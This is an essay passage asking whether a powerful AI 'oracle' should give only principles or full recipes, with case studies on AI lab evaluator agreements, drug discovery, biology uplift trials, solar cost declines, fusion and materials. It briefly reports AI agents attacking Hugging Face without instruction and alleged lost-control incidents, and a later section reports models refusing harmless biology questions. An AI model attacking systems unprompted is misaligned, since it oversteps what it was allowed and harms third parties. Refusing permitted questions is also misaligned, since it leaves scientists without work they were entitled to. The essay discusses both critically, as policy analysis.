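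About six weeks later came an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
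- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible.

The first step specifies who should do what, suggests the nonprofit METR as an evaluator, and includes a commitment by Anthropic to start at once. The other two steps are closer to maxims, since they leave open what the standards would require, how fast would be too fast, and who would act first.

The first step has also progressed fastest. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised on 12 September to adopt it too. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, says that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't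 see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more limited arrangement involving four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied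 that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

Progress on the vaguer steps is harder to judge. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test advanced models, but Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that the talks began before Amodei's essay, after a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.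 It is hard to settle whether the hotline counts as progress on Amodei's third step, or on the letter's request, just as it is hard to settle whether a doctor saw a patient "sooner if necessary".

### Other explanations for what followed

This doesn't show that advice has to name actions, because the most specific step was also the easiest. A company can admit evaluators without slowing down or waiting for a rival, a legislature or China. According to Reuters, the companies were promoting outside evaluation as a way to advance safely without slowing development. To separate the effect of being specific from the effect of being easy, someone would have had to propose a specific action that was difficult, such as halting all large training runs until March.

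Anthropic did not exactly take anyone's advice either, since its own chief executive wrote the proposal. The 1,224 employees had no power to commit a company to anything. OpenAI was therefore the only company that took up an action somebody else had named, and it had other reasons to do so. In July, a swarm of its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, and the public was alarmed.

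Later pressures can explain why OpenAI carried out part of its promise, but not why it made the promise, because they came afterward. At the end of September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's November announcement cited the accord but didn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleged some 80 incidents of lost control.

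Anthropic had commercial reasons as well. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may gain from looking careful and from a slower race. The idea was also close to existing practice, since METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the previous year and Apollo had tested OpenAI's training methods.

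The letter may have had more influence than its vague request suggests. Amodei used its title for his essay and linked to the letter when he stated his goal, and Altman used the same phrase in his reply. This looks like conceptual use. The employees had supplied a way of describing the problem, and within two months the heads of two companies were using it to make commitments. But Amodei was already worried about the same dangers, so he might have written a similar essay with a different title.

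The case does show fairly clearly that much can depend on details after everyone has agreed on the action. Even a specific-sounding term like "employee-like access" leaves open whether an evaluator may read Slack or talk to an engineer without permission. The companies had to fill in those details, and NDTV reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A chemist who gets only a principle from the oracle has to work out the details by experiment, which is difficult, but nature has no interest in the result. A company that fills in the details of a policy restricting it can use each gap to weaken the policy, and an oracle that gave only principles would leave all of those gaps open.

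A well-chosen general phrase can limit the damage. Von Arx criticised OpenAI's programme by asking people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. This comparison gave critics a standard they could apply to details nobody had foreseen, without a list of required permissions. The phrase "meaningful access" would have been just as short but almost useless for judging those details.

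Amodei has since moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law that would include risk assessments, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of the risk assessments but asks who would do the auditing and who would decide whether an assessment is good enough. Under the rule, an oracle could help with both questions if Congress supplied a list of candidates, but it couldn't draft the clause.

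### Whether named actions are dangerous

A blanket rule would forbid the oracle to recommend embedded evaluators by name, and it is hard to see what danger this would prevent. Anyone who can follow a recipe for a poison can use it, but only Congress can act on the advice "Congress should pass this law by 1 March", and it has to debate the law in public. A lone attacker who reads that advice gains no new ability. Most policy advice is similar, so a targeted rule would let a government asking about taxes, schools or AI inspections have the full answer, including the draft bill.

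In some cases the diagnosis is more dangerous than the recommended action. Suppose a government asks how to protect an election, and the oracle answers that the register of voters would be the easiest target for a forger. That answer is a principle, or close to one, and an attacker could use it to choose a target. If the oracle also recommended printing a paper copy of the register in every district by 1 October, that advice would be of little use to the attacker, yet a rule allowing only principles would withhold it while publishing the weakness.

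Other advice is dangerous because of what the asker wants. A general planning a surprise attack, a party planning to rig an election and a colonel planning a coup are all asking for strategy, and each needs a named action with an actor and a date. A targeted rule should therefore list the seizure of power among its hazardous subjects, along with pathogens and weapons. Leaving out the actions would not be enough, because a colonel who already has two complete plans needs only to hear which is more likely to succeed. The operator would also have to withhold rankings and forecasts about seizing power.

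## Cures for disease

A good answer about a disease has to pass through laboratories, factories and clinical trials before it helps a patient, whereas a minister can act on good advice the day she hears it. Each stage needs details that the previous one did not supply. The cholesterol drugs from the *Amgen* case are a good example because they began with a principle.

Liver cells carry receptors that pull cholesterol out of the blood, and the protein PCSK9 makes the cells destroy those receptors. In 2003, researchers in France found that some families with dangerously high cholesterol had an overactive form of PCSK9. Other people are born with a version that doesn't work, and they have low cholesterol and few heart attacks. Anyone who knows this mechanism also knows that a drug has to block PCSK9, which is the drug's *target*, the part of the body it should act on.

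Finding a molecule that blocks PCSK9 is much harder, as the Supreme Court recognised when it called Amgen's patent instructions for finding such antibodies "research assignments". A full answer from an oracle would list the amino acids of an antibody that works. Companies would need little help making it, because they already routinely grow antibodies in living cells, usually from hamsters.

The next step is clinical trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works and for the right dose, and phase III checks the result in a large group. American regulators approved two antibodies against PCSK9 in 2015, largely because they lowered cholesterol. It took until 2017 for a trial with more than 27,000 patients to show that one of them also prevented heart attacks. An oracle could have named the best dose in advance, but regulators would still have wanted the trial.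 The drugs initially cost about $14,000 a year, and insurers often refused to pay.

| Step | Is a principle enough to go on? |
|---|---|
| From mechanism to target | Often, if a drug can reach the target |
| From target to molecule | Rarely, because chemists must make and test many candidates |
| From molecule to manufacture | Yes for a familiar kind of drug, no for a new kind |
| From manufacture to approval | Enough to plan a trial, but even a full answer can't replace one |
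| From approval to bedside | Mostly, because the obstacles are price and supply |

The word "often" in the first row includes cases with very long delays. Linus Pauling and his colleagues traced sickle-cell disease to faulty haemoglobin in 1949, but regulators did not approve a gene-editing treatment until 2023. That treatment relies on a second principle, that weakening a gene called BCL11A restarts production of a fetal form of haemoglobin. Everyone carries genes for this form, but they shut down after birth. An oracle that gave only principles could have supplied both principles in one conversation, though doctors would still have had to wait for somebody to invent gene editing.

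### What a good target is worth

Genetics provides a rough measure of how much a principle helps. If people born with a certain version of a gene tend to get a disease, that is evidence that the gene plays a part in causing it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, collected 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. Of these, 2,166 had genetic support. They then calculated the relative success,

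RS = P(success with genetic support) / P(success without it),

where success means getting from phase I to the market. The answer was 2.6. It rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from a catalogue of mostly rare inherited disorders, where researchers can usually be surer which gene is responsible. In most areas of medicine, genetic support made the most difference in phases II and III, when companies learn whether the drug works in patients.

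About 10% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, a figure that King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, also give. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026) has a similar one in newer data, with approval for 4,564 of 37,377 pairings outside cancer, or 12%. Suppose that 5% of programmes have genetic support, which is close to what Minikel and colleagues found. If p is the chance of approval without support, then

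0.95 × p + 0.05 × 2.6p = 10%,

so p is about 9.3%, and the chance with support is about 24%. A company would need about eleven unsupported programmes for each approved drug, but only about four supported ones. If every programme cost $100 million, an invented figure, the cost per approved drug would fall from about $1.1 billion to about $420 million. The real saving would be smaller, because successful programmes go on to the largest and most expensive trials.

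That is a large gain from one fact about a gene, but 76 of every 100 supported programmes would still fail. Minikel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that programmes that did start from genetic evidence took an average of 13 years from the genetic discovery to the first trial and 21 years to approval.

The figure of 2.6 may overstate what an oracle's principle would add. Most of the genetic evidence was found after the programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a 2023 review, warns that choosing targets on genetic grounds might help less than such retrospective studies suggest. King and colleagues found that evidence from single-gene diseases also predicted later successes, which is somewhat reassuring.

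But an oracle could give us much more information than a genetic study does. Most of the data did not show whether a drug should block the gene's product or boost it. An oracle could tell us that "blocking this protein in adults stops the disease, even after symptoms have begun", which would rule out many of the ways a supported programme now fails.

The figure also leaves out the hardest step in the table, because it compares only programmes that already had a molecule good enough to test in people. Most genetic leads never get that far. Studies of type 2 diabetes since 2020 have linked another 645 genes to the disease, and marketed drugs target only two of them. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested about 1.1% of all genetically supported pairings of a gene with a disease. So drug companies already have far more principles of this kind than they can use, and a new one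 might go unused too.

Researchers would gain more from learning which of their existing leads is best. An oracle could pick the most promising of the 862 genes now linked to type 2 diabetes, and the principles-only rule would allow this because the answer only ranks existing leads.

### The retained share for one drug

These figures allow a rough estimate of the retained share. Suppose a cure is worth 100 if patients can have it today and loses 5% of its value for each year of delay. Without an answer from the oracle, a company has a 9.3% chance of success after 21 years, for an expected value of 3.2. With a full answer, including the molecule, it can skip the 13 years before the first trial. If the oracle is always right, the company is certain to succeed after the remaining 8 years, and the value is 66.3.

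The value of the principle depends on how much better it is than today's genetic evidence. The chance and the delay in the second column below are guesses. Both columns ignore costs.

| | As good as genetic evidence | Much better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 24% | 60% |
| Years to approval | 21 | 13 |
| Value with the principle | 8.2 | 30.8 |
| Retained share | 8% | 44% |

Even the better principle keeps less than half of the value the oracle could have added. The loss comes from the search for a molecule, not from the slow trials. Every route includes the trials, so if regulators cut them from eight years to four, all the values would rise by the same proportion and the share kept would stay the same.

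The calculation covers one company, but a published principle could help many. If ten companies each had an independent chance, the retained share in the first column would rise from 8% to about 24%. Companies aiming at the same target tend to fail for the same reasons, though, so the true figure is probably between the two.

### The phage-tail hypothesis

One AI system has already produced a principle that biologists could compare with their own results. Phages are viruses that infect only bacteria. Each has a shell full of DNA and a tail that attaches to bacteria, usually of a single species. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, short stretches of DNA that are found inside bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own shell but has to take its tail from a phage. The group had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different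 species of bacteria, including one that appeared in seven species, and wanted to know how they got there.

The researchers put the question to Google's Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. They gave it only the research question, an introduction and a list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that, two days later, the top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs spread by joining the tails of many different phages. The hypothesis was correct, and it is a clear example of a principle.

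The laboratory chose a question it had already answered because a new answer might have taken years to check. It had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, according to Levey in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*. The group removed genes to find out which parts came from the phage and which from the cf-PICI, and used an electron microscope to show that bacteria release shells with no tails. It then mixed such shells with tails from phages of another species, and found that the DNA could enter bacteria it could not enter before.

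The group had also reached the hypothesis by itself. It writes that its earlier findings had led it to suspect that the shells might join the tails of other phages. A paper it published in 2023 showed cf-PICIs taking phage tails, though the group then thought this happened only inside a single cell. Everything the researchers gave Co-Scientist was already public, according to thinkmicrobe in *ay ay ay ai*. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that the study was "more of a showcase paper" and that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information into something new.

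So Co-Scientist saved the group no time on this question. Its two days are not comparable with the group's ten years, because the group spent much of that time finding out whether the idea was true. If a trustworthy oracle had given the group the same sentence a decade earlier, it might have spared them many dead ends. A full answer would have added little, because a specialist laboratory already knows how to remove a gene and use an electron microscope. The retained share is therefore probably high for explaining how something works.

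The other hypotheses on the list are better evidence of a gain. Thinkmicrobe quotes Penadés as saying that the next four all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. Penadés and colleagues (2025) note in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that an AI's hypothesis can take decades to validate, so it may be a long time before anyone knows whether that one is correct.

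None of this is a cure yet. It belongs to the first row of the table. To stop resistance from spreading this way, a doctor would still need something that keeps the shells and tails apart.

### When the answer is a molecule

Co-Scientist also proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and most of the value was in the names of the drugs. Gottweis and colleagues had it search existing drugs for new uses. Cancer specialists picked five of its suggestions, and three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked for candidates with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and tested three. One worked: KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. The dose needed to halve growth was 18 times lower in one line of leukaemia cells than in a line of non-leukaemia cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive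 than the non-leukaemia cells.

Researchers had already looked into blocking IRE1α in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6. Under a principles-only rule, the oracle would have told them to block IRE1α but not to use KIRA6, which was the only part they didn't know.

The rule does less harm when the drug is already on the market. Binimetinib, an approved skin cancer drug and one of the three that worked, blocks a protein called MEK. If an oracle said only "try blocking MEK", a doctor could look up the handful of approved drugs that do so. Factories already make these drugs, and doctors already know which doses are safe. Because the missing details are public, the principle is close to a recipe.

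Even a recipe can fail. Binimetinib acted on most of the leukaemia cells at very low doses, but an earlier phase II trial in patients who had already had many treatments found only limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. Gottweis and colleagues stress that a drug that works in cells may still fail in patients, because the body may break it down too quickly or it may affect other organs.

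A result from August 2026 shows a principle losing all its value. Doctors have known for about a century that phages can kill harmful bacteria, and that if the bacteria become resistant to one phage, another may still work. The difficulty is finding another phage in time. Contrary Research (2026), an investment research group, describes a paper in *Science* in which Stanford researchers used AI models trained on DNA to write complete phage genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses, and a mixture of them wiped out *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural phage the designs were based on. The natural phage can't infect people, according to Felix's *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*.

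An oracle that said "use a phage that the bacteria can't resist" would have told these researchers nothing, because all the new value was in the exact order of the letters in each genome. Felix also raises the question of how producing a working design differs from understanding why it works. Some of an oracle's best answers may be designs that work for reasons no one can state briefly, and the rule would then leave it with nothing useful to give. A targeted rule might not help either, since an operator would probably count the design of any virus as hazardous, even one that attacks only bacteria.

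### Detailed instructions in the hands of beginners

A written recipe still needs someone who can carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI help adds for people with almost no laboratory experience. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks, including growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. Together, the tasks model the work of producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy.

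Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading AI models, whose safety filters were switched off. All participants had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but their only laboratory instructions were the goals of the tasks. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

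The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the central tasks.

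Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Part of laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which is hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look under a microscope. This suggests that more written detail may not help a beginner much. A trained researcher, who already has this knowledge, could get a result from the same text.

In biology, a principles-only rule withholds details, which is supposed to stop a dangerous beginner without much hindering a hospital research group. But if the details help experts a great deal and beginners only a little, the rule mainly hinders the people the oracle is meant to help.

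The trial supports this only weakly. Both groups could look up published instructions, so the trial measured only what an AI added to those and did not compare principles with recipes. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, which a superintelligent oracle presumably would not do. They date from mid-2025, and current models are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, so tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than biologists tend to think.

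### Scientists' complaints about restricted models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that passed conversations about sensitive topics to an older, weaker model. For many scientists, it was the first powerful model that would not discuss their subject. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that one user got a refusal after typing "Tell me about mitochondria." Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies cancer, said the model refused everything he asked, even "hello", and suspected his past conversations about biology were the reason. Anthropic said it had needed to "block most queries tied to biology work" at first, and that it planned to give biologists access without these safeguards.

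The complaints continued in July. NDTV Profit (2026) describes screenshots of the model refusing to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and to list ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The model's notice to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August.

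A principles-only rule would have allowed all these answers, because an explanation of mitochondria or metamorphosis is a principle and a list of open questions contains no instructions. The scientists had run into filters that reacted to the topic, or perhaps to the user's history, however much detail the answer needed. Their complaints are evidence of the harm done by refusals and false alarms, but they are very little evidence of how useful the scientists would have found an answer without its details.

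Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models a more specialised question. When doctors look for an infection by sequencing the DNA in a patient's sample, human DNA can make the microbe's hard to detect. One remedy uses saponin, a soap-like substance, to break open the human cells so that an enzyme can destroy their DNA. The question was why this works best in very salty water. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and so did four models that anyone can download. Quick, an expert on the method, scored their answers between 60% and 85%.

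This was one question with one judge, but the question was about a mechanism, so the filter blocked the kind of answer that a principles-only rule is meant to allow. The refusal also probably gave little protection, since the researchers got equally good answers elsewhere for a few cents to about a dollar each. If an oracle knew things no other model did, people could not get around its refusals by asking another model.

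False alarms would do less harm under a principles-only rule. When a filter mistakes a scientist's harmless question for a dangerous one and the oracle refuses, she gets no answer. If the oracle gave the principle instead, she would still get a full answer to the mitochondria and saponin questions, and would miss only the details on others.

If the filter worked well, a targeted rule would barely hinder most drug research, because a drug such as an antibody against PCSK9 is no use as a weapon. The exceptions would be in the subjects that Anthropic's August change left blocked, which include virology and toxicology. Drug companies depend on toxicology, since a molecule that hits its target is still useless if it destroys the liver. An oracle could help a great deal by identifying drugs that will harm the liver before any patient takes them. The rule permits such answers, but the operator would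 have to watch for long series of these questions, because they could also help someone search for a poison.

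## Clean energy

Engineers have known the main principles of clean energy for decades. A solar cell works because light knocks electrons loose in silicon and an electric field inside the cell pushes them in one direction. Bell Labs built a practical one in 1954. Physicists had worked out by the 1930s that fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei join into heavier ones. An energy company would gain nothing if an oracle told it either of these things. It would rather know how to make a cheaper panel, or a fusion machine that pays for itself.

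### Why solar panels became cheap

A solar module, which is a finished panel, cost about $29 per watt to make in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, both in 2015 dollars. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, divided this fall among its causes. They began with an equation that amounts to

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × yield),

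where yield is the fraction of the output that isn't faulty. Factory costs per module shrink as the plant grows, in proportion to K^(−0.27), where K is the number of modules it makes in a year. A plant ten times as large therefore has factory costs about 46% lower for each module. Kavlak and colleagues filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012 and calculated how much each variable had contributed.

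| Cause | Change from 1980 to 2012 | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% to 15.2% of sunlight converted | 23% |
| Other materials | Cheaper glass, metal pastes and so on | 21% |
| Silicon price | $126 to $26 a kilogram | 16% |
| Silicon used | Slices 0.5 mm thick to 0.18 mm, with less waste | 14% |
| Size of each slice | 90 to 243 square centimetres | 11% |
| Plant size | 1 to 1,000 megawatts of modules a year | 11% |
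| Yield | 75% to 95% | 7% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a leftover term for factory costs pushed the other way.

Kavlak and colleagues also sorted these changes by the kind of activity behind them. Research and development accounts for 59% of the fall, economies of scale for 22%, and learning from routine production for 7%. The research and development category includes any improvement that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. The physics of the cell stayed the same, and most of the work went into saws that cut thinner slices, coatings that reflect less light, and better ways of casting silicon.

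Plant size mattered more later, accounting for 36% of the fall in cost between 2001 and 2012, while efficiency accounted for only 12%. These figures depend on how the analyst builds the equation. Gregory Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the fall up to 2001 to plant size, whereas Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8% to it, partly because Nemet assumed that every cost shrinks in a bigger plant.

Their equation also gives a rough estimate of how much a complete answer would have saved. Suppose an oracle had taught a manufacturer in 1980 every technique of 2012, but the manufacturer still had a small factory making about 17,000 modules a year and paid the 1980 price for silicon. The modules would have cost about $2.80 a watt. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because some of the savings on glass and metal came from buying in bulk. But on this estimate, technique alone could have removed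 around 90% of the cost, and only the last drop from $2.80 to $1.08 required big factories and cheap silicon.

A principles-only rule would block nearly all of that technique. "Use thinner slices" is a principle, but engineers in 1980 already knew that thinner slices would save silicon. They needed a way to cut slices a fifth of a millimetre thick without breaking them. A few principles would have been more useful, such as that a cell loses many of its electrons at defects on its surface, so it helps to coat the surface with something that repairs them. Even then, somebody had to find the right coating and a cheap way to apply it to millions of cells.

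A government would have lost less than a manufacturer by not having the recipe. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels, assuming that companies did half of the research. In 1980, the forecast "If you pay people to install silicon panels, the panels will cost about a dollar a watt in thirty years" would have been very valuable to a finance ministry, which could have acted on it without a recipe.

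### Fusion after the Lawson criterion

In 1955, the British engineer John Lawson calculated how well a fusion machine has to perform to be useful. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and can heat the rest of the fuel. The fuel keeps itself hot, a condition called *ignition*, if the helium supplies heat at least as fast as the fuel loses it. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give a modern version of the calculation, which comes to

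¼n²⟨σv⟩E ≥ 3nT/τ + Cn²√T.

The left side is the heating. Here n is the number of nuclei in a cubic metre, T is the temperature, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the energy of the helium nucleus. The first term on the right is heat leaking out, where τ is the time the fuel would take to leak as much heat as it contains. The second is energy lost as radiation, with C a constant. Rearranging gives the Lawson criterion for ignition,

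nτ ≥ 3T / (¼⟨σv⟩E − C√T).

The fuel has to be hot enough, and dense enough for long enough. Below about 50 million degrees, radiation carries off more energy than the helium supplies, so the fuel can't ignite in this model at any density. The smallest value of nτ that works is 1.6 × 10²⁰, at about 300 million degrees. In a machine that holds the fuel with magnets, the fuel is typically about 250,000 times thinner than air and would have to keep its heat for roughly a second and a half.

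Like "an antibody that blocks PCSK9", the Lawson criterion is more useful for recognising success than for predicting which designs will achieve it. It rules out designs that are too cold or lose heat too quickly, but Lawson didn't address how to hold the fuel in place, a problem physicists have worked on ever since.

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all developing magnetic machines by 1957. In 1997 the best such machine, the Joint European Torus in England, released 64% as much fusion energy as the heating put in, a gain of 0.64. The other main route is to crush a tiny capsule of fuel with lasers. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which uses 192 laser beams, reached a gain of about 0.7 in August 2021 and 1.5 on 5 December 2022 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). The December result was the first time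 a controlled experiment had released more fusion energy than the lasers delivered to the target, 67 years after Lawson's report.

NIF had been working towards this since 2009, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). Its scientists had the principle, the building and the lasers for those thirteen years, but they still had to find out what was going wrong inside a capsule that implodes in a few billionths of a second.

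A recent change to the fuel capsule is an example of what they were looking for. The capsule's carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which protects the fuel from heating too early. In the old design, the tungsten sat in an even layer with sharp edges. Simulations suggested that the sudden change in density at those edges mixed shell material into the fuel, cooling the fuel. In the new design, the amount of tungsten rises and falls gradually. Two shots with the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old ones, according to a Russian-language report from November, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

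This is a small detail in an old field, but an oracle could have conveyed most of it through the principle that sharp edges in the tungsten layer mix the shell into the fuel. NIF's scientists had the software to work out a better profile and suppliers to make it. So a field with famous governing principles can still contain many lesser ones that nobody has noticed. The retained share of these lesser principles may be high for a specialist team with good equipment, but few teams have such equipment.

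Fusion was still some way from supplying electricity in late 2026. The record at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), set in April 2025, was 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical laser fusion plant would need a gain of about 100, and a magnetic one about 20. OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target* reports that NIF's lasers draw far more energy than the fusion releases, and that a power plant would have to fire its lasers 5 to 20 times a second. In February 2026, NIF's director, Brunton, reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy.

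No magnetic fusion machine has yet reached a gain of 1. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) expects its SPARC machine to be the next after NIF to reach that gain, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, by the company's own writer (Shankland, 2026). CFS plans to start SPARC in 2027, according to a news report reposted on the Brothers Judd Blog (*THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT*, 2026). It has also published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, the power plant it wants to build after SPARC (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*).

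The most valuable short answer for fusion may be a ranking of reactor designs. Companies are pursuing several quite different ones, and private investors put nearly $9 billion into the field between 2021 and 2025, according to Jacobs in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*. An investor could choose a design knowing only which would produce the cheapest electricity. Jacobs describes materials as the most stubborn obstacle, because reactor walls have to survive years of bombardment by neutrons. To solve that problem, engineers would need an alloy's exact composition and the way to make it.

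### Naming a material and making it

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reports that 380,000 of them should be stable, so they wouldn't decompose into something else. A crystal's formula and structure are a design, so a strict rule would withhold them. But a chemist who had them would still need a recipe, including which powders to mix and how hot the furnace should be, and wouldn't know whether the product would be good for anything.

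A second project published the same day tried to close this gap. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, took predicted compounds as targets and worked out a first recipe for each from the published literature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software used X-rays to identify the product. If the attempt failed, the system changed the recipe and tried again. In 17 days it made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, according to the abstract listed by QxMD. Even at that rate, one such laboratory would need about 430 years to make all of GNoME's stable crystals.

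Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed the claim in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined the A-Lab's products, 43 by their count, and concluded that none was a new material. One common problem was disorder. The predictions gave every element its own fixed position in the crystal, but in a real crystal two similar elements often share positions at random. The result is often a compound that chemists already know, and its X-ray pattern can look much like the predicted one. The critics found that the A-Lab's software could not yet read such patterns reliably.

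The robots clearly made something, but there is a dispute about whether the products were new and correctly identified. That dispute weakens any hope that a laboratory could complete an oracle's short answers automatically, because the laboratory would have to know when it had succeeded. If the oracle were allowed to look at the X-ray pattern and answer "Is this the right compound?", a yes or no would help a great deal, and the rule would permit that answer.

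The field still has not solved the problem. In 2019 the chemist John Gregoire called synthesis "a primary bottleneck in materials R&D" in an abstract for a conference talk, because computers could predict materials so quickly. More recently, Web Directions' *Why There Is No "AlphaFold for Materials"* summarised an interview with Heather Kulik, a chemical engineer at MIT. It lists several reasons why materials science has no equivalent of AlphaFold, the AI system that largely solved the prediction of protein shapes. There is too little varied data on which reactions will occur, AI substitutes for physical simulation often behave in "wacky" ways, and automated laboratories still struggle to replicate human skill. One interview is thin evidence about a field, but it fits the A-Lab dispute.

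### A theory of superconductors

In energy, the best case for principles is high-temperature superconductivity, because nobody knows the principle that governs it. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but every one that works at ordinary pressure has to be very cold. Physicists have had a good theory of the older kinds since 1957. In 1986, two researchers in Zurich found a family of ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and physicists still disagree about why.

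Suppose an oracle gave a correct theory of which materials superconduct at room temperature. Unlike the Lawson criterion, the theory would let the reader predict which candidates work. A computer could apply it to GNoME's 380,000 crystals and every known compound, reducing a list too long to test to a few dozen candidates. The theory might also show that no such material exists at ordinary pressure, which would be a complete answer and would let the search stop.

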